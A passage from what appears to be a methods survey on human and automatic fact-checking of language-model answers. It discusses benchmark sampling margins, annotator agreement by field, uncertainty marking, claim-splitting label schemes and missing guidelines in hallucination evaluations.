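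The claims also come only from answers that eleven models from 2024 or earlier gave to questions about misinformation in Japan, and newer models may make subtler mistakes. For a rate near 60%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 6 points with 250 claims, and the real margin is wider because errors in the same answer tend to be correlated. Only 70 of the refuted claims answer the question directly, and for those the margin is at least 11 points.

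Unlike the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the benchmark keeps nearly every claim from its answers, in their natural proportions. A researcher can therefore also calculate a negative predictive value for similar answers, as long as they include the undecided claims or state that the result covers only claims the evidence settles.

Niwa and colleagues report macro-F1 and accuracy instead of a true-negative rate, but one of their results limits how high that rate could be. When they gave the model LLM-jp-4 each claim with the decisive passage, it marked 54% of claims "supported". When they added the original question and the full answer, it marked 93% "supported", although they had instructed it to judge only the claim. At most about 122 claims therefore received any other label. Even if all of these were refuted claims, the model would have marked at least half of the 250 refuted claims "supported".

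The same set could be used to test how well ordinary raters judge claims. A team could mix the refuted claims with an equal number of supported ones, hide the evidence, and have new raters search for their own. At the benchmark's rate of about $2.50 per judgement, one rating for each of 500 claims would cost about $1,250, plus somewhat more for the time spent searching.

Building the set was much more expensive. Three judgements per claim cost about $7.50 and took nine minutes, or about $86 for each of the 170 answers. Min and colleagues estimated that people would have charged $26,000 to check 6,500 biographies, or $4 each. Checking a claim that could be on any subject requires a wider search than checking one about a person with a Wikipedia page, and three people judged each claim.

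### Disagreement over scientific claims

People often disagree about whether the evidence in front of them supports a claim. In the June 2026 pilot on scientific claims by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, the two annotators' overall agreement on support was 72%, with a kappa of 0.30, but agreement varied widely by field.

| Field | Same label | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 85% | 0.57 | 65% |
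| Engineering | 72% | 0.39 | 54% |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 61% | 0.28 | 46% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 69% | 0.19 | 62% |
| Arts and humanities | 73% | 0.06 | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The prevalence effect explains the low kappa for the arts and humanities, but not the figure for the physical sciences, where chance agreement is below 50%. With two labels, that can happen only if one annotator calls most claims supported and the other calls most of them unsupported. The two must have applied different standards, so the share of "unsupported" claims in that field depended heavily on which annotator labeled them.

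These figures cover only claims that both annotators considered worth checking scientifically. They agreed on whether a claim was worth checking 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29. Both rejected "CNN-transformer based models lead to more accurate representations in image classification" because "more accurate" has no stated comparison. They disagreed about whether to check the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings for medical implants. They also disagreed about the claim that migration caused by climate change "can create fertile ground for conflict". One annotator took "conflict" to mean conflict of any kind, and the other found the claim too vague. The word "can" makes the claim nearly as hard to refute as KNEXT's "may" statements.

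Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts with those of two automatic checkers. VeriScore's verdicts matched the annotators' 69% of the time (kappa 0.27). OpenFActScore, which used survey papers as its source, matched them 61% of the time (kappa 0.05). But the annotators had relied mainly on the web snippets that VeriScore had found, and the researchers note that VeriScore's higher agreement may come from this shared evidence rather than from a better program.

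### Asking raters to record their uncertainty

In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, four hired annotators and one of the researchers judged claims from a language model's answers about news stories. They chose a label for each claim, then marked separately whether they felt uncertain. The researchers told annotators in the instructions that nobody would be penalised for admitting doubt.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which nobody reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the rest. Annotators used the separate question about uncertainty, unlike the "Cannot Decide" option in the STRIVE study, and the claims they marked were evidently harder to judge. Each person need not have been unsure often, because if five annotators each marked about 11% of claims independently, about 44% of claims would have at least one mark.

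Metropolitansky and Larson found both plain mistakes and reasonable differences in interpretation among the claims on which annotators disagreed. Uncertainty marks are more useful for deciding which claims need another annotator or a clearer instruction than for deciding which to remove. A team that removed all the uncertain claims could report an alpha of 0.68, but the remaining claims would be easier than those in real answers.

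The instructions also distinguish refuted claims from those that lack evidence more carefully than most. For example, they divide the claim "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population" into three parts: India became the most populous country, it had done so as of 2021, and China was the most populous before that.

| What the articles contain | Label |
|---|---|
| Evidence for all three parts | All parts are supported |
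| India overtook China in 2022 | At least one part is refuted |
| India overtook China, with no date | Insufficient evidence |
| Evidence for and against a part, with no way to decide | Conflicting evidence |

If any part of a claim is refuted, the whole claim is labelled "refuted", even if only a date is wrong. This is logically correct, since a claim is false if any part of it is false. But it makes the share of refuted claims depend on how finely a program splits the text. If the claim with the wrong date were split into three, with the date in only one of them, two would be supported and one refuted.

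For their main results, Metropolitansky and Larson merged "refuted" and "insufficient evidence" into "not fully supported", which applied to 26% of the claims. The merged label suits a test of whether a model kept to its sources, but calculating how often a checker recognises contradicted claims would require the two original labels.

They also compared their labels with earlier annotations of the same news stories. They had labelled 78 of the 79 claims that followed from statements previously judged faithful as "fully supported", a true-positive rate of 99%. The comparison included no statements already known to be unfaithful, so it provides no true-negative rate.

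### Missing guidelines and agreement figures

Readers can interpret labels like these only if researchers publish what they asked the raters and how far the raters agreed. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination (content that a model invents or gets wrong) from 61 papers published between 2019 and 2024.

The papers provided no annotation guidelines for 18 of the 64 evaluations, so a reader can't tell whether an annotator who found no evidence had to choose "hallucinated". Only six evaluations gave annotators examples. In 11, it was unclear which source the annotators had used to check the text.

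According to the survey's text, 27 of the evaluations reported no agreement figure, although one of its charts puts the number at 20. In one of the 27, a single annotator judged each example, so there was no agreement to measure. Seven others did not report how many annotators took part. Among the 37 that reported agreement, Schmidtová and colleagues classed it as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two.

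A survey of papers on hallucination suggests that some researchers may leave out low agreement figures because reviewers might reject the paper. If so, the published figures make human judgements of hallucination look more consistent than they are. The survey asks reviewers to accept low agreement when a team has tested its instructions and explains the result, since some tasks are open to interpretation. It also gives no agreement figure for its own data, which one researcher extracted from the papers and two others later rechecked in full.

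Even when papers defined their ratings, the definitions were sometimes unclear. One paper's instructions assigned a score of 1 to any text containing something incorrect, and added that "gibberish also gets this". A high count of 1s could therefore come from false claims, meaningless ones or both, as with KNEXT's "I disagree".
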